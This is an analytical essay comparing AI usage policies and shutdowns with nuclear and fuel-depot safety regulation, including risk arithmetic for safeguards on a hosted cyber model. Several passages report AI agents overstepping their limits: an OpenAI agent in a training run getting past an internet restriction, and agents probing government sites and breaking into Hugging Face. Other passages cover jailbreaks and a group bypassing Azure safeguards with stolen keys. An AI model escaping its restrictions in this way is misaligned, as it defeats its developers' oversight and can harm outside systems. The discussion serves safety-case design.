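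Not all of these were violations of xAI's policy. The group counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and it is arguable whether such pictures are "pornographic". The ban on sexualising children was clearer, and even 23,000 violations of it in 11 days would be a serious loss of control.

On 9 January 2026 X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers, who could still make sexualised images. On 14 January, 16 days after the start of the sampled period, X announced that it had blocked the account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Reuters reporters later tested Grok with photographs of one another. In February they reported that it had produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, including some where they had told Grok that the person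 didn't consent.

The images were on a public website and journalists were writing about them within days, so difficulty detecting them doesn't explain the delay. xAI could have switched off image editing while it worked on a fix. Instead, early in January, Elon Musk, who runs the company, warned that users who made illegal content would face consequences. Suing or banning users may deter some of them, but the product would still have produced the same image for anyone else who asked.

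The Reuters tests also show why a developer has to check a correction after announcing it. X's announcement concerned Grok's account on X, but people could also use Grok elsewhere. A plant operator who repaired an alarm would test it before relying on it again, and would want to know whether other units had the same fault.

### What counts as shutting down a model

A reactor operator who can't bring the plant back within a limit in the allowed time shuts the reactor down. A developer that hosts its model can respond in partly similar ways, such as closing an account, withdrawing a feature, sending requests to a weaker model, or switching the model off for everyone. The right response depends on the fault. Closing an account will stop a single criminal group, but it would have done little about Grok, because the fault was in the product.

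Anthropic switched off its model Claude Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026. Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had declared the company's most advanced models a security risk and banned access for all non-US users. The Japanese technology site @IT, in *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), cites Mozilla's chief technology officer as explaining that Anthropic cut off Americans too because it could not determine users' nationality in real time. Companies that relied on the model lost it without notice.

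The government set this limit, and Anthropic's response matches what the IAEA asks of an operator who can't tell whether a plant is within its limits. It also shows that a developer can stop a hosted model quickly, but that doing so badly affects customers who have done nothing wrong. Developers therefore have good reason to prepare narrower actions in advance, such as the ability to turn off one tool or one group of accounts.

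OpenAI's pause in September 2026 covered its own use of its models as well as their training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tools, a term it defined broadly.

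This was a sensible place to stop. A model without tools can still write dangerous text, but it can't reach another computer system by itself, much as a crew that has stopped moving fuel can't drop any. OpenAI also made a considerable sacrifice without a regulator ordering it to.

What triggered the pause is less clear. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a rule beforehand that would have let anyone look up which condition it had failed to meet. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety rules for its most capable models, ties safeguards to capability thresholds, and an agent can get past a network restriction without crossing any of them.

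OpenAI set its restart condition after the event as well, saying it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. No outsider can check whether this condition has been met, because it depends on the company's own confidence. ONR would also notice that the event was not the first of its kind. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in August the company had announced a two-week pause in part of its training.

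OpenAI could fairly reply that a rule written in advance might have been too narrow, whereas using its judgement allowed it to pause far more than the run in which the fault appeared. But a developer can commit to a minimum response and keep the discretion to do more. For example, a rule could require staff to stop a training run within five minutes if an agent contacts any unapproved outside system, and to stop all similar runs within a day unless they can show that those runs don't share the fault.

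The rule could then allow a restart after engineers have closed the route and independent testers have failed to get out in 3,000 attempts. By the same arithmetic as for the sampled conversations, the testers could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. This estimate would cover only the kinds of attempt they had made, and a training run may contain millions of attempts, so the developer would have to justify choosing 3,000. Someone would also have to decide whether the evidence was good enough. The NRC makes that decision after an American reactor exceeds a safety limit, whereas OpenAI reserved it for itself.

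## Legal enforcement under a site licence and under a contract

OpenAI could reserve the restart decision for itself because it did not train models under a regulator's licence. A British nuclear site licence has 36 standard conditions. Condition 31 lets ONR direct the licensee to shut down any plant or process on the site, and the licensee then needs ONR's consent to start up again.

### Who has to comply

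A site licence binds the company that runs the plant, while a usage policy binds the AI developer's customer. The plant company derives the operating rules in its own safety case, the licence makes them compulsory, and a public regulator enforces them. The AI developer writes the usage policy and is the only party that can enforce it, and it loses the customer's fees if it closes the account.

The nuclear entries in this table draw on ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), which reprints the conditions.

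| | Nuclear site licence | AI usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | The company that runs the plant | The customer |
| Who enforces it | ONR | The developer |
| What enforcement costs the enforcer | No lost sales | The customer's fees |
| Who can demand records | ONR can require copies of the licensee's compliance records | The developer has its own logs, but needs a contract term to see the customer's records |
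| Where the hazardous material can go | Nuclear material can normally go only to another regulated nuclear site, unless ONR consents | The customer can send the model's output to anyone |

A licensee is under financial pressure too, since a reactor that is shut down sells no electricity, but ONR can order it to shut down. Suppose a security firm pays a developer £3 million a year for the cyber model, and its testers keep attacking systems outside the verified list. Suspending the firm for a month would cost the developer £250,000, and nobody can force the developer to do it. The developer may well do it anyway to protect its reputation. But the millions of account bans that Anthropic reports are poor evidence of how a developer would treat such a customer, because closing a free or cheap account costs the developer almost nothing.

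### The duty in Licence Condition 23

Paragraph (3) of Condition 23 gives legal force to the limits that the licensee has identified in its safety case under paragraph (1). The licensee must ensure that operations comply with them "at all times".

Some licence conditions only require the licensee to make and implement adequate arrangements, but ONR points out that Condition 23 imposes its requirements directly. A licensee would therefore still be in breach if its staff ignored an excellent procedure. ONR interprets the words "at all times" according to what is reasonably practicable and what the safety case argues, so for some limits they may mean one check per shift.

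Paragraph (3) also requires the person supervising an operation to tell the licensee at once if they see anything that may affect the operation's safety. The licensee must act, then record, investigate and report the matter. ONR also learns about disagreements inside the company through other conditions. The licensee must have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, at least one of them independent of the licensee's operation, and must tell ONR if it intends to reject the committee's advice.

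An AI developer under a similar licence would have to be much more careful about what it assumed, because even an implicit limit counts as an operating rule. If its safety case assumed that customers would test only systems they were authorised to test, the developer would have a legal duty to ensure that they did. Publishing a clause would not fulfil that duty, and the developer would probably have to block commands to unlisted systems.

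Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, breaching a licence condition is a criminal offence. Prosecutors can charge the licensee and anyone with duties on the site who committed the breach. The Crown Court can impose an unlimited fine and up to two years in prison. ONR responds in proportion to the seriousness of the breach, and can give advice, send a warning letter or serve a formal notice before it considers going to court. Prosecuting every breach would give licensees a reason to keep quiet about small ones.

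A leak at Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, led to prosecution. In April 2005 staff found that about 83,000 litres of acid containing dissolved nuclear fuel had escaped from a broken pipe, unnoticed for months. The liquid stayed inside a sealed, steel-lined cell and injured nobody. The operator pleaded guilty to breaching three licence conditions, on operating instructions, safety mechanisms and leaks, and in 2006 a court fined it £500,000. Prosecutors didn't have to show that anyone had suffered a loss, whereas an AI developer that sues a customer for damages generally must.

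### The corroded lid at Davis-Besse

A limit can be legally binding and still be breached without anyone noticing. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, found a cavity about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle for years and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held the water in there, and it was not designed to withstand the pressure.

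The plant's technical specifications allowed no leakage through the pressure boundary, the vessel and pipes that contain the high-pressure water. If staff found any, they had six hours to bring the reactor to hot standby and another 30 to reach cold shutdown.

A separate limit allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources. Staff checked this by comparing the water they put into the system with the water they could account for. The nozzle leaked too slowly to push the total over this limit, so the plant met the limit that staff could readily measure while breaking the stricter one.

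Other signs were rust-coloured deposits of boric acid that had built up on the lid and rust particles that repeatedly clogged air filters in the building. In August 2001 the NRC warned reactor operators about the risk of cracked nozzles and wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, persuaded the agency to let it wait until mid-February.

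In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest until then, for violations that included operating with the leak and giving the agency inaccurate information. FirstEnergy paid the fine. In January 2006 its nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution, and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Juries later convicted two former employees.

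The NRC did not allow the plant to restart until March 2004. Repairs and replacement electricity during the shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $600 million, roughly 110 times the fine.

Public enforcement failed here for years, and the regulator agreed to a delay while the lid was corroding, so a safety case shouldn't treat a law as proof of compliance either. But once workers had found the cavity, FirstEnergy could not restart the reactor on its own judgment, and people who had misled the regulator were prosecuted. A customer who misleads an AI developer about its permission to test a system may be breaking hacking laws, but under the contract it risks little more than losing its account.

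### What a developer could sue for

To enforce its usage policy in court, a developer has to identify a legal right that the customer has violated. Henderson and Lemley (2025) examine the possible legal grounds under American law in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* and find most of them weak.

An ordinary software licence is powerful because of copyright. Copying a program without permission infringes its owner's copyright, and a licence gives permission on certain conditions. A user who breaks one of those conditions loses the permission, and the owner can sue for infringement, but only if the owner has a copyright.

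Henderson and Lemley argue that AI developers probably have no copyright in a model's weights. American copyright requires a human author, but an automated training process sets the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes methods and processes, and the weights are essentially a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. A developer could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros in which a computer stores a program, although people can't read it either. Henderson and Lemley respond that object code comes from text that programmers wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

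Copyright in the model's output is no better a basis for enforcement. The US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produced without enough human creative control, and most developers give their users whatever rights exist in the output. The software that runs the weights may well have copyright protection, but users can usually run the same weights with different software.

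A developer without a copyright can still sue for breach of contract if the customer agreed to one. American courts generally enforce terms that users must click to accept, but not terms that are merely posted on a website. Most large hosted services require that click. Open-weight models often don't, because people upload copies with the licence altered or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy hasn't agreed to the developer's terms.

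The next obstacle is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract claims arise under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state claims that are in substance copyright claims. Courts disagree about when a contract claim falls into that category.

| Case | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) | A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so it differs from copyright and a court can enforce it |
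| *ML Genius v. Google* (2022) | Genius, a lyrics website that did not own the lyrics, could not use its terms to stop Google copying its transcriptions |
| *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) | X could not use its terms to build a private copyright system over its users' public posts |

Under the reasoning in the two later cases, a ban on training rival models with a model's output is the most likely to fail, because its main purpose is to control copying. Henderson and Lemley consider narrow clauses about harmful conduct, such as impersonating real people or writing malicious code, more likely to be enforceable. This helps a developer's safety case somewhat, since it would rely on those clauses. But even they could fail if more courts adopt the broad reasoning in the X case.

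A developer that overcame these obstacles would still need a useful remedy. Damages normally compensate claimants for their own losses. If a customer uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, and the developer may struggle to prove any loss. The developer could ask for an injunction, a court order to stop, but it would have to find the customer first, and the order might come long after the attack.

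A contract also binds only its parties. If a customer passes on a harmful output or a downloaded model, the recipient owes the developer nothing under the contract. Plutonium is easier to control because the next holder is normally subject to nuclear regulation as well.

Henderson and Lemley also reject several legal claims that don't depend on a contract. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with lawful access to a computer doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, just by breaking the rules on how to use it. Talking a model into answering a forbidden question therefore probably doesn't violate the Act. In California, a claim for trespass to a computer requires harm to the computer itself, and a forbidden prompt uses the server in the same way as any other prompt.

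Developers have their own reason to avoid a test case. They trained their models on enormous amounts of text from other people's websites, in some cases possibly in breach of those sites' terms. A ruling that strengthened website terms could help the owners of that text sue them. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, partly for breach of Reddit's user agreement.

The terms still have some use. Henderson and Lemley note that corporate customers may comply just to avoid a long lawsuit, even one they would probably win, and that the developer of a hosted model can withdraw access without going to court. Some narrow clauses may also survive a challenge. They advise policymakers to forbid harmful uses by statute and to distrust promises of private enforcement until a court has tested them.

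### What companies have taken to court

Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over its usage restrictions. Meta came fairly close in 2023, when it sent copyright takedown notices to websites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model. It gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices.

Their finding dates from December 2024. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that on 19 December that year, Microsoft sued ten people it could not yet identify. The company accused them of using stolen credentials and custom software to get into its service, which hosts OpenAI models, and generate harmful content.

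Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a supply chain in which creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price, and users generated the content. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, a law firm's note on the amended complaint, adds that the content included intimate images of celebrities made without their consent. By then Microsoft had traced developers of the tools to Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

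According to ChannelE2E's *Microsoft sues hackers over alleged use of breached Azure OpenAI services*, a temporary restraining order in the suit let Microsoft take over the group's internet domain and redirect its traffic to Microsoft's investigators. Microsoft credits the first filing with helping it learn more about the operation, so a lawsuit can help detect misuse as well as punish it.

Microsoft's lawsuit is weak evidence that a court would enforce a usage policy against a customer. Microsoft accused the group of violating its acceptable use policy, but the claims CyberScoop lists are under federal laws on hacking, copyright circumvention, trademarks and racketeering. The hacking claim was much stronger than it would be against an ordinary user, because the group had allegedly broken in with stolen keys. Henderson and Lemley expected claims against people who bypass a login to do better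 than claims based on terms alone. If a paying customer had made the same images from its own account, Microsoft would have had to rely on the weaker claims.

xAI has asked a court for money over its terms, though not because of misuse. In January 2026 a woman sued the company over sexualised images that Grok had made of her. The Associated Press reported that xAI countersued, claiming that she had broken her user agreement by suing outside Texas. The clause that xAI went to court over protected the company from an inconvenient lawsuit.

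### Terms that protect the provider

In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined the terms of 86 generative AI tools. A substantial majority required users to bring disputes in the provider's home territory, excluded claims for negligence and capped damages. The overwhelming majority let the provider change the terms at any time, without giving users the same right.

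Newman and Sawicki found that 51% of the tools had a clause sending disputes to private arbitration, and 47% barred users from joining a class action. Both restrictions were less common than in an earlier survey of online terms in other industries, where the figures were 66% and 65%.

If customers could easily sue over harm from a poorly controlled model, the developer would have a financial reason to keep the model within its safety case even without a regulator. These clauses remove much of that reason, at least for harm to customers, by excluding liability for negligence and capping damages. British law also caps what a nuclear operator must pay after an accident, but it makes the operator liable without proof of fault, and the operator cannot remove that liability by having visitors agree to terms.

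The terms may not influence customers much either. Newman and Sawicki cite a 2014 study of internet users in which only 0.2% clicked through to the terms. A rule that hardly anyone reads can't do much to prevent an honest mistake, though it can still help a company defend itself in court.

### Laws that use the terms and laws that bypass them

Governments can back a contract term with law by requiring developers to include and enforce it. California's AI Transparency Act does this for one narrow purpose, which is to make AI-generated content traceable. It requires large providers of generative AI to put a hidden marker in the images, video and audio their systems produce. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company, by contract, to preserve the marking capability.

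If the provider discovers that a licensee has disabled the marking, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The state legislature postponed the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

The 96-hour limit resembles a completion time in a technical specification, and it binds the provider, which can't overlook a breach just because the licensee is a good customer. But the limit starts to run only when the provider learns of the breach, and the licence provisions set no schedule for checking, so a provider that never checks might never have to act. Revocation is also much weaker for an open-weight model, because the licensee still has a working copy. The duty is a useful model for a safety case only if the developer adds surveillance and a way to cut off access.

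The European Commission relies less on terms of use. In February 2025 it published guidelines on the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm. The Commission expects providers to exclude these practices in their terms of use and also to build effective and verifiable safeguards into their systems against misuse they can reasonably foresee, as far as is feasible and proportionate.

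The guidelines aren't binding, and courts make the final decision on what the Act means. But the prohibitions are law, and the maximum fine for breaking one is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The qualification about feasible and proportionate measures lets a provider argue about cost, much as ALARP does, but the guidelines don't require the provider to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

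Public authorities can also act against misuse without relying on the developer's terms. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make intimate images of people without their consent. The licences of such models commonly forbade this, but Henderson and Lemley found no developer that had sued the people doing it. The city sued under California's unfair competition law, so it didn't need a copyright in the weights or a contract with the websites.

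Amendments to the EU AI Act that entered into force in July 2026 add bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed exempting systems with effective safety measures that stop users from making intimate images of real people without consent. A usage policy alone would not qualify for that exemption, and a developer should check the adopted text's provisions on safeguards before relying on them.

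When Grok produced sexualised images, xAI could decide for itself how quickly to change the product and which users to pursue. Once the ban applies, European authorities will be able to investigate the system and fine its provider without showing that any user broke xAI's terms.

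## Estimating how much risk a usage restriction removes

Neither a site licence nor a contract guarantees that people will comply, so a safety case that relies on a rule needs an estimate of how much risk the rule removes. Engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots often make such estimates with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which calculates how often an accident will happen despite the measures meant to prevent it. An AI developer can make the same calculation for a hosted model, and a reviewer can use the result to see how much the safety case depends on the usage policy.

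### Multiplying through the layers

LOPA starts from an initiating event, such as an operator's mistake, that would lead to an accident if nothing stopped it. Analysts estimate how many times a year this event will happen. They then list the protection layers, which are separate measures that could each stop the accident, and estimate how often each one would fail when needed. If f is the yearly frequency of the initiating event and P₁, P₂ and so on are the layers' probabilities of failure, then

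accident frequency = f × P₁ × P₂ × ... × Pₙ

The analysts repeat this for every initiating event they can find, add up the results and compare the total with a target.

British guidance on using LOPA at fuel depots followed an explosion at Buncefield, Hertfordshire, in December 2005, when about 300 tonnes of petrol overflowed from a storage tank and the vapour ignited. The fire burned for several days, and five companies later had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The Process Safety Leadership Group, which brought together industry, trade unions and regulators, included detailed rules for LOPA calculations in its final report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009).

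The group gives the example of an operator who does a task once a week and makes a particular mistake once in 100 attempts. That comes to 52 × 0.01, or 0.52 mistakes a year. Suppose the mistake is failing to stop the flow of petrol into a tank. The other numbers in this table are invented.

| What has to go wrong | Probability | Frequency so far, per year |
|---|---|---|
| An operator fails to stop the filling | | 0.52 |
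| A second operator fails to respond to a separate alarm | 0.1 | 0.052 |
| An automatic shut-off valve fails | 0.01 | 0.00052 |
| The air is calm enough for a large cloud of vapour to form | 0.1 | 0.000052 |

The last row isn't a protection layer, because weather isn't a safeguard designed to prevent accidents. Analysts may still include it, since the Buncefield explosion happened in calm, stable conditions. The result is about one explosion in 19,000 years, assuming every such cloud ignites. For an explosion that could kill 11 to 50 people, the group's risk matrix classes a frequency between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million a year as tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This depot falls within that range.

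### What a layer must do to earn credit

A company could make almost any plant look safe by multiplying in the failure probabilities of more protection layers. To prevent this, the Process Safety Leadership Group allows credit for a layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable.

An effective layer includes a way to detect the danger, determine what to do, and do it in time, without help from any other layer. A high-level alarm is only part of a layer, because somebody still has to close a valve. Chambers, an engineer at HSE's laboratory, shortens this test to "detect – think – do" in his 2016 presentation, *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*. He adds that companies often claim credit for an operator's check after considering only whether the operator would detect the hazard.

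An independent layer shares no sensor, valve or person with the initiating event or with another layer. In the tank example, suppose the operator who failed to stop the filling also has to answer the alarm. An operator who has fallen asleep will fail at both. In the simplest form of LOPA, the analysts would then give the alarm no credit. The explosion frequency would rise from 0.000052 to 0.00052 a year with the same equipment, which is higher than any frequency on the group's matrix.

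The third test, auditability, is whether the company can show that a layer still works as well as it did at first. The company must know how the layer's performance could decline, what to check and how often, and how to confirm that staff are doing the checks properly. *LOPA and Human Factors*, a paper from the consultancy Process Improvement Institute, similarly requires evidence for whatever probability of failure the analysts choose. It notes that some companies give no credit to layers that depend on people, partly because human error is difficult to measure.

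HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* (2020) limits the risk reduction a company can claim for an operator's response to an alarm to a factor of ten. To claim more, the company must manage the alarm, the operator and the equipment together as a safety instrumented system, which must meet a demanding engineering standard. Even claiming a factor of ten requires more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary alarm does. The Process Safety Leadership Group also wants someone always present who is well practised in the response and has enough time to carry it out.

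The group gives a written procedure no separate credit for reducing risk. A procedure cannot identify a hazard or perform an action, so the group counts it as part of the performance of the people who follow it.

### Policy text, identity checks, bans and classifiers

| Measure | Effective by itself? | Independent? | How staff could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | No, it neither detects misuse nor stops it | No, it relies on the person whose misuse is the initiating event | Compare the behaviour of customers who have and haven't had a reminder |
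| Identity check | Only at sign-up | Only partly, because its value depends heavily on bans | Send in applicants with false documents |
| Account ban | No, something else has to detect the misuse | No, if a classifier triggers it | Break the rules from test accounts |
| Classifier with an automatic block | Yes, for the requests it recognises | Possibly, if it doesn't share its weaknesses with the model's own refusals | Pay skilled people to get past it |

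By these tests, the text of a usage policy gets no credit as a protection layer. The initiating event is a customer's decision to misuse the model, and the policy relies on that same customer to decide not to misuse it. The analysts gave the alarm at the fuel depot no credit for the same reason.

The policy can still contribute to another layer of protection, as an operating procedure does in a plant. Staff use it to judge which accounts to close, and the contract gives the developer the right to close them. A measurement of how often staff close the right accounts already includes any contribution from the policy, so claiming a further risk reduction for the policy would count that contribution twice.

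An employee who reviews alerts can be part of a complete protection layer if there is time to see the alert, understand it, decide what to do and stop the account before the attack succeeds. If the developer can show that its reviewers usually do this in time, HSE's cap suggests crediting the layer with reducing risk by a factor of at most ten. But a model that can write an exploit in half an hour, as Anthropic's Mythos did in a test, may leave reviewers too little time for the layer to be credited with any reduction.

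### When one control depends on another

The probability that two controls both fail is

P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

To estimate the probability that safeguards A and B both fail, layer of protection analysis (LOPA) multiplies their individual failure probabilities. The result is correct only if B is equally likely to fail whether or not A has failed, which is why the independence test matters so much.

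*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose classifiers block harmful requests and log each incident. If a user repeatedly makes suspicious requests, the developer suspends their account, then warns them, and finally bans them. This is a sensible design, but the developer can't ban anyone whose requests the classifiers never flagged.

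Suppose the classifier misses one dangerous request in ten, and staff fail to ban one in five of the users it flags. The ban depends on the classifier's log, so it can't stop a request that the classifier missed, and the combined failure rate is still 0.1. Multiplying the two rates would give 0.02, which is too low by a factor of five.

The ban does more good earlier, while an attacker is still looking for wording that gets past the classifier. If the search takes 200 attempts and the developer bans each account after five flagged requests, the attacker will need 40 accounts. Opening them takes 40 hours at an hour each, or 80 days if an identity check makes each one take two days. Without bans, the attacker would have to pass the identity check only once, so much of the check's value depends on the bans, which in turn depend on the classifier.

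The classifier, staff bans and the barrier to opening a second account can all fail together. Someone who buys wording that already works from another attacker doesn't have to test different prompts, so the classifier flags nothing, staff don't ban the buyer, and the buyer never needs a second account.

Refusals and classifiers may share a weakness too. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe trains the model and its classifiers on the same known jailbreaks. This fixes known problems efficiently, but a new kind of jailbreak might get past both.

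ONR tells its inspectors that dependence is often overlooked and is hard to remove completely from human actions. It advises against claiming several "independent" administrative controls to reach an unrealistically high level of protection. An AI developer could make this mistake by claiming that its usage policy, a tick-box, an annual reminder and a signed promise each halve the risk, and so together reduce it by a factor of 16. But all four depend on the same customer's willingness to comply, and a customer who lies when ticking the box will probably lie when signing the promise.

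### The hosted cyber model in numbers

Suppose that, without safeguards, the hosted cyber model would lead to one serious event a year, such as a break-in that shuts down a hospital's computers. Its technical safeguards together fail once in every 100 such attempts. The developer's target is 0.002 events a year, or one in 500 years. These inputs are illustrative. For comparison, HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The developer's target is ten times less strict, on the assumption that a serious cyber event will usually kill far fewer people.

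| Credit for the usage policy | Calculation | Serious events per year | Meets the target of 0.002? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 0.01 × 1 | 0.01 | No |
| It halves the risk | 1 × 0.01 × 0.5 | 0.005 | No |
| It reduces the risk by a factor of ten | 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.001 | Yes |

The developer meets the target only by claiming that the policy reduces risk by a factor of ten, which is the most HSE normally allows for a trained operator responding to a well-managed alarm. To meet the target exactly, the policy would have to prevent four out of every five serious events. The developer could have tested the technical safeguards by paying people to attack them, but it has no such test for the policy, so its safety case depends on the number with the least evidence.

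The claim looks even weaker when the analysts separate the causes. A review for HSE of companies' LOPAs found that some had missed initiating events and so may have underestimated how often the companies would need their protection. The five causes below come from the earlier fault analysis of this model. Their frequencies are invented and add up to one a year, and the credit given to the policy is deliberately generous.

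| Cause | Events per year without safeguards | Effect of the policy | Events per year with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer lies about having permission | 0.50 | Halves them | 0.25 |
| An honest customer mistakes the boundary | 0.10 | Reduces them by a factor of ten | 0.01 |
| A thief uses a tester's account | 0.20 | None | 0.20 |
| The model moves unprompted to another system | 0.15 | None | 0.15 |
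| The developer's staff test the model and it reaches an outside system | 0.05 | None | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.66 |

If the technical safeguards work equally well against all five causes, the result is 0.66 × 0.01, or 0.0066 events a year, more than three times the target. If the policy stopped every dishonest customer and every honest mistake, the other three causes would still produce 0.004 events a year, so better compliance with the policy can't bring this model within its target.

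The last cause may produce more events than the table shows. The figure of one failure in 100 doesn't apply to tests in which staff switch the safeguards off. If they did so in every test, this cause alone would produce 0.05 events a year, or 25 times the target. The developer would need a separate barrier around the test environment and a separate estimate of how often that barrier fails.

### Evidence that a policy deters misuse

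A developer may reasonably argue that a usage policy reduces risk by discouraging people from attempting prohibited uses, but would need to support that claim like any other. On this view, analysts should account for the policy in the frequency of the initiating event rather than treat it as a protection layer. The developer would still need evidence because ONR's definition of an administrative control includes human actions that make an initiating event less frequent.

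Newman and Sawicki cite evidence that hardly anyone reads the terms. If a usage policy deterred everyone who read it and nobody else, and 0.2% of people read it, it would reduce a rate of one event a year to 0.998. This probably understates the effect, because people can know that a company forbids hacking without reading its terms. But many of them also know that hacking is a crime, and the developer can't credit its policy with deterring people whom the law already deters. Ban totals don't measure deterrence either, because they count the people whom the policy didn't deter.

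A developer that hosts the tools could test deterrence by showing a reminder to a random half of its customers before each security test. In a hypothetical result, 600 of the 100,000 customers who don't see the reminder try to test a system outside their verified list, compared with 450 of the 100,000 who do. This 25% reduction is too large to be due to chance. If serious events fell by the same proportion, their frequency would drop from 0.01 to 0.0075 a year, still nearly four times the target.

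Most of the 600 would probably be careless testers with no plan to attack anyone, and a reminder that helps them may do nothing to stop a criminal group. The measurement could also be wrong if the developer counted only the violations it detected. Some dishonest customers might respond to the reminder by hiding their activity, and the fall in detected violations would look like deterrence. Recording which systems the hosted tools try to reach would avoid much of this problem, though a customer with a forged letter of permission would still appear to comply.

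Until a developer has results of this kind, it could adopt the rule that the Process Safety Leadership Group applies to one worker checking another's work, which is to claim no risk reduction if in doubt. Such strictness can be expensive. Analysts who make conservative assumptions at every step of a LOPA can overestimate the gap in a plant's protection, and the company may spend a lot of money closing it. An AI developer could also overspend if its policy really did prevent many serious events. But it could still claim credit for the policy after collecting evidence, without the risk of learning from an accident that it had claimed too much.

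### Random faults and people who adapt

The calculations so far have given each safeguard a fixed probability of failure. For plant equipment, engineers can often derive this number. Chambers gives the usual formula,

P = λ × T ÷ 2

where λ is how many dangerous, unnoticed faults the equipment develops per year and T is the number of years between tests. A fault may appear at any time between two tests, so on average the equipment is out of action for half the interval before anyone finds out. If a shut-off valve develops 0.02 such faults a year and staff test it annually, P is 0.01. If they test it every six months, P falls to 0.005.

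The formula works because a fault in the valve has nothing to do with whether the tank is about to overflow. But an attacker may decide to use a model because its classifier has failed. Someone who finds wording that works will use it again, and may sell it or post it online. Even if the developer measured one failure in 100 before release, it can't predict from that rate how the classifier will perform after thousands of people have spent months looking for a way past it.

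Suppose the cyber model's safeguards fail once in 100 attempts in a normal week. Then someone publishes wording that defeats them every time, and the developer takes a week to fix the problem. If attackers spread their attempts evenly over the year, the average probability of failure is

(51 ÷ 52 × 0.01) + (1 ÷ 52 × 1) = 0.029

With no credit for the policy, the model would then produce 0.029 serious events a year, almost three times the earlier figure. If half of the year's attempts came in that week because attackers had heard the news, the safeguards would fail against about half of all attempts, and the figure would be roughly 0.5. If attempts were spread evenly over the year, fixing the problem within a day would reduce the figure from 0.029 to 0.013. For these safeguards, the speed of the repair can matter more than the failure rate the developer measured before release.

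### Bans and identity checks as time costs

Clymer and colleagues instead account for bans and identity checks by estimating how much extra work these controls cause for a novice. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice who has to spend weeks getting past safeguards has less time for the rest of the plan and is more likely to fail or give up.

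The developer first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, a group of people paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to get answers to them, and the developer records how long this takes. When the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds a penalty to their recorded time. It doesn't actually ban them, because they would waste time opening new accounts.

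A second red team measures how large the penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods the testers can't use, such as buying a stolen identity. The developer needs to do this only once for a given set of identity checks.

The next step turns time into risk. Let p(t) be a novice's chance of causing the harm after t weeks of work with an unprotected model. If the safeguards add E weeks to that work, the novice needs t + E weeks to have the same chance. The expected harm per year is then

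a × D × the average chance of success

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average harm from a successful one. The average is taken over novices who are willing to spend different amounts of time. To get the uplift, the extra harm due to the model, the developer subtracts the harm that would have happened if the model didn't exist.

In an invented example, novices make ten attempts a year and will spend up to 12 weeks on each. Getting past the classifiers and refusals takes three weeks, and replacing banned accounts takes one more.

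| Situation | Weeks left for the plan | Chance of success | Successes per year | Extra successes due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 12 | 1% | 0.10 | |
| Model without safeguards | 12 | 6% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Classifiers and refusals | 9 | 3.6% | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Classifiers, refusals, bans and identity checks | 8 | 3% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

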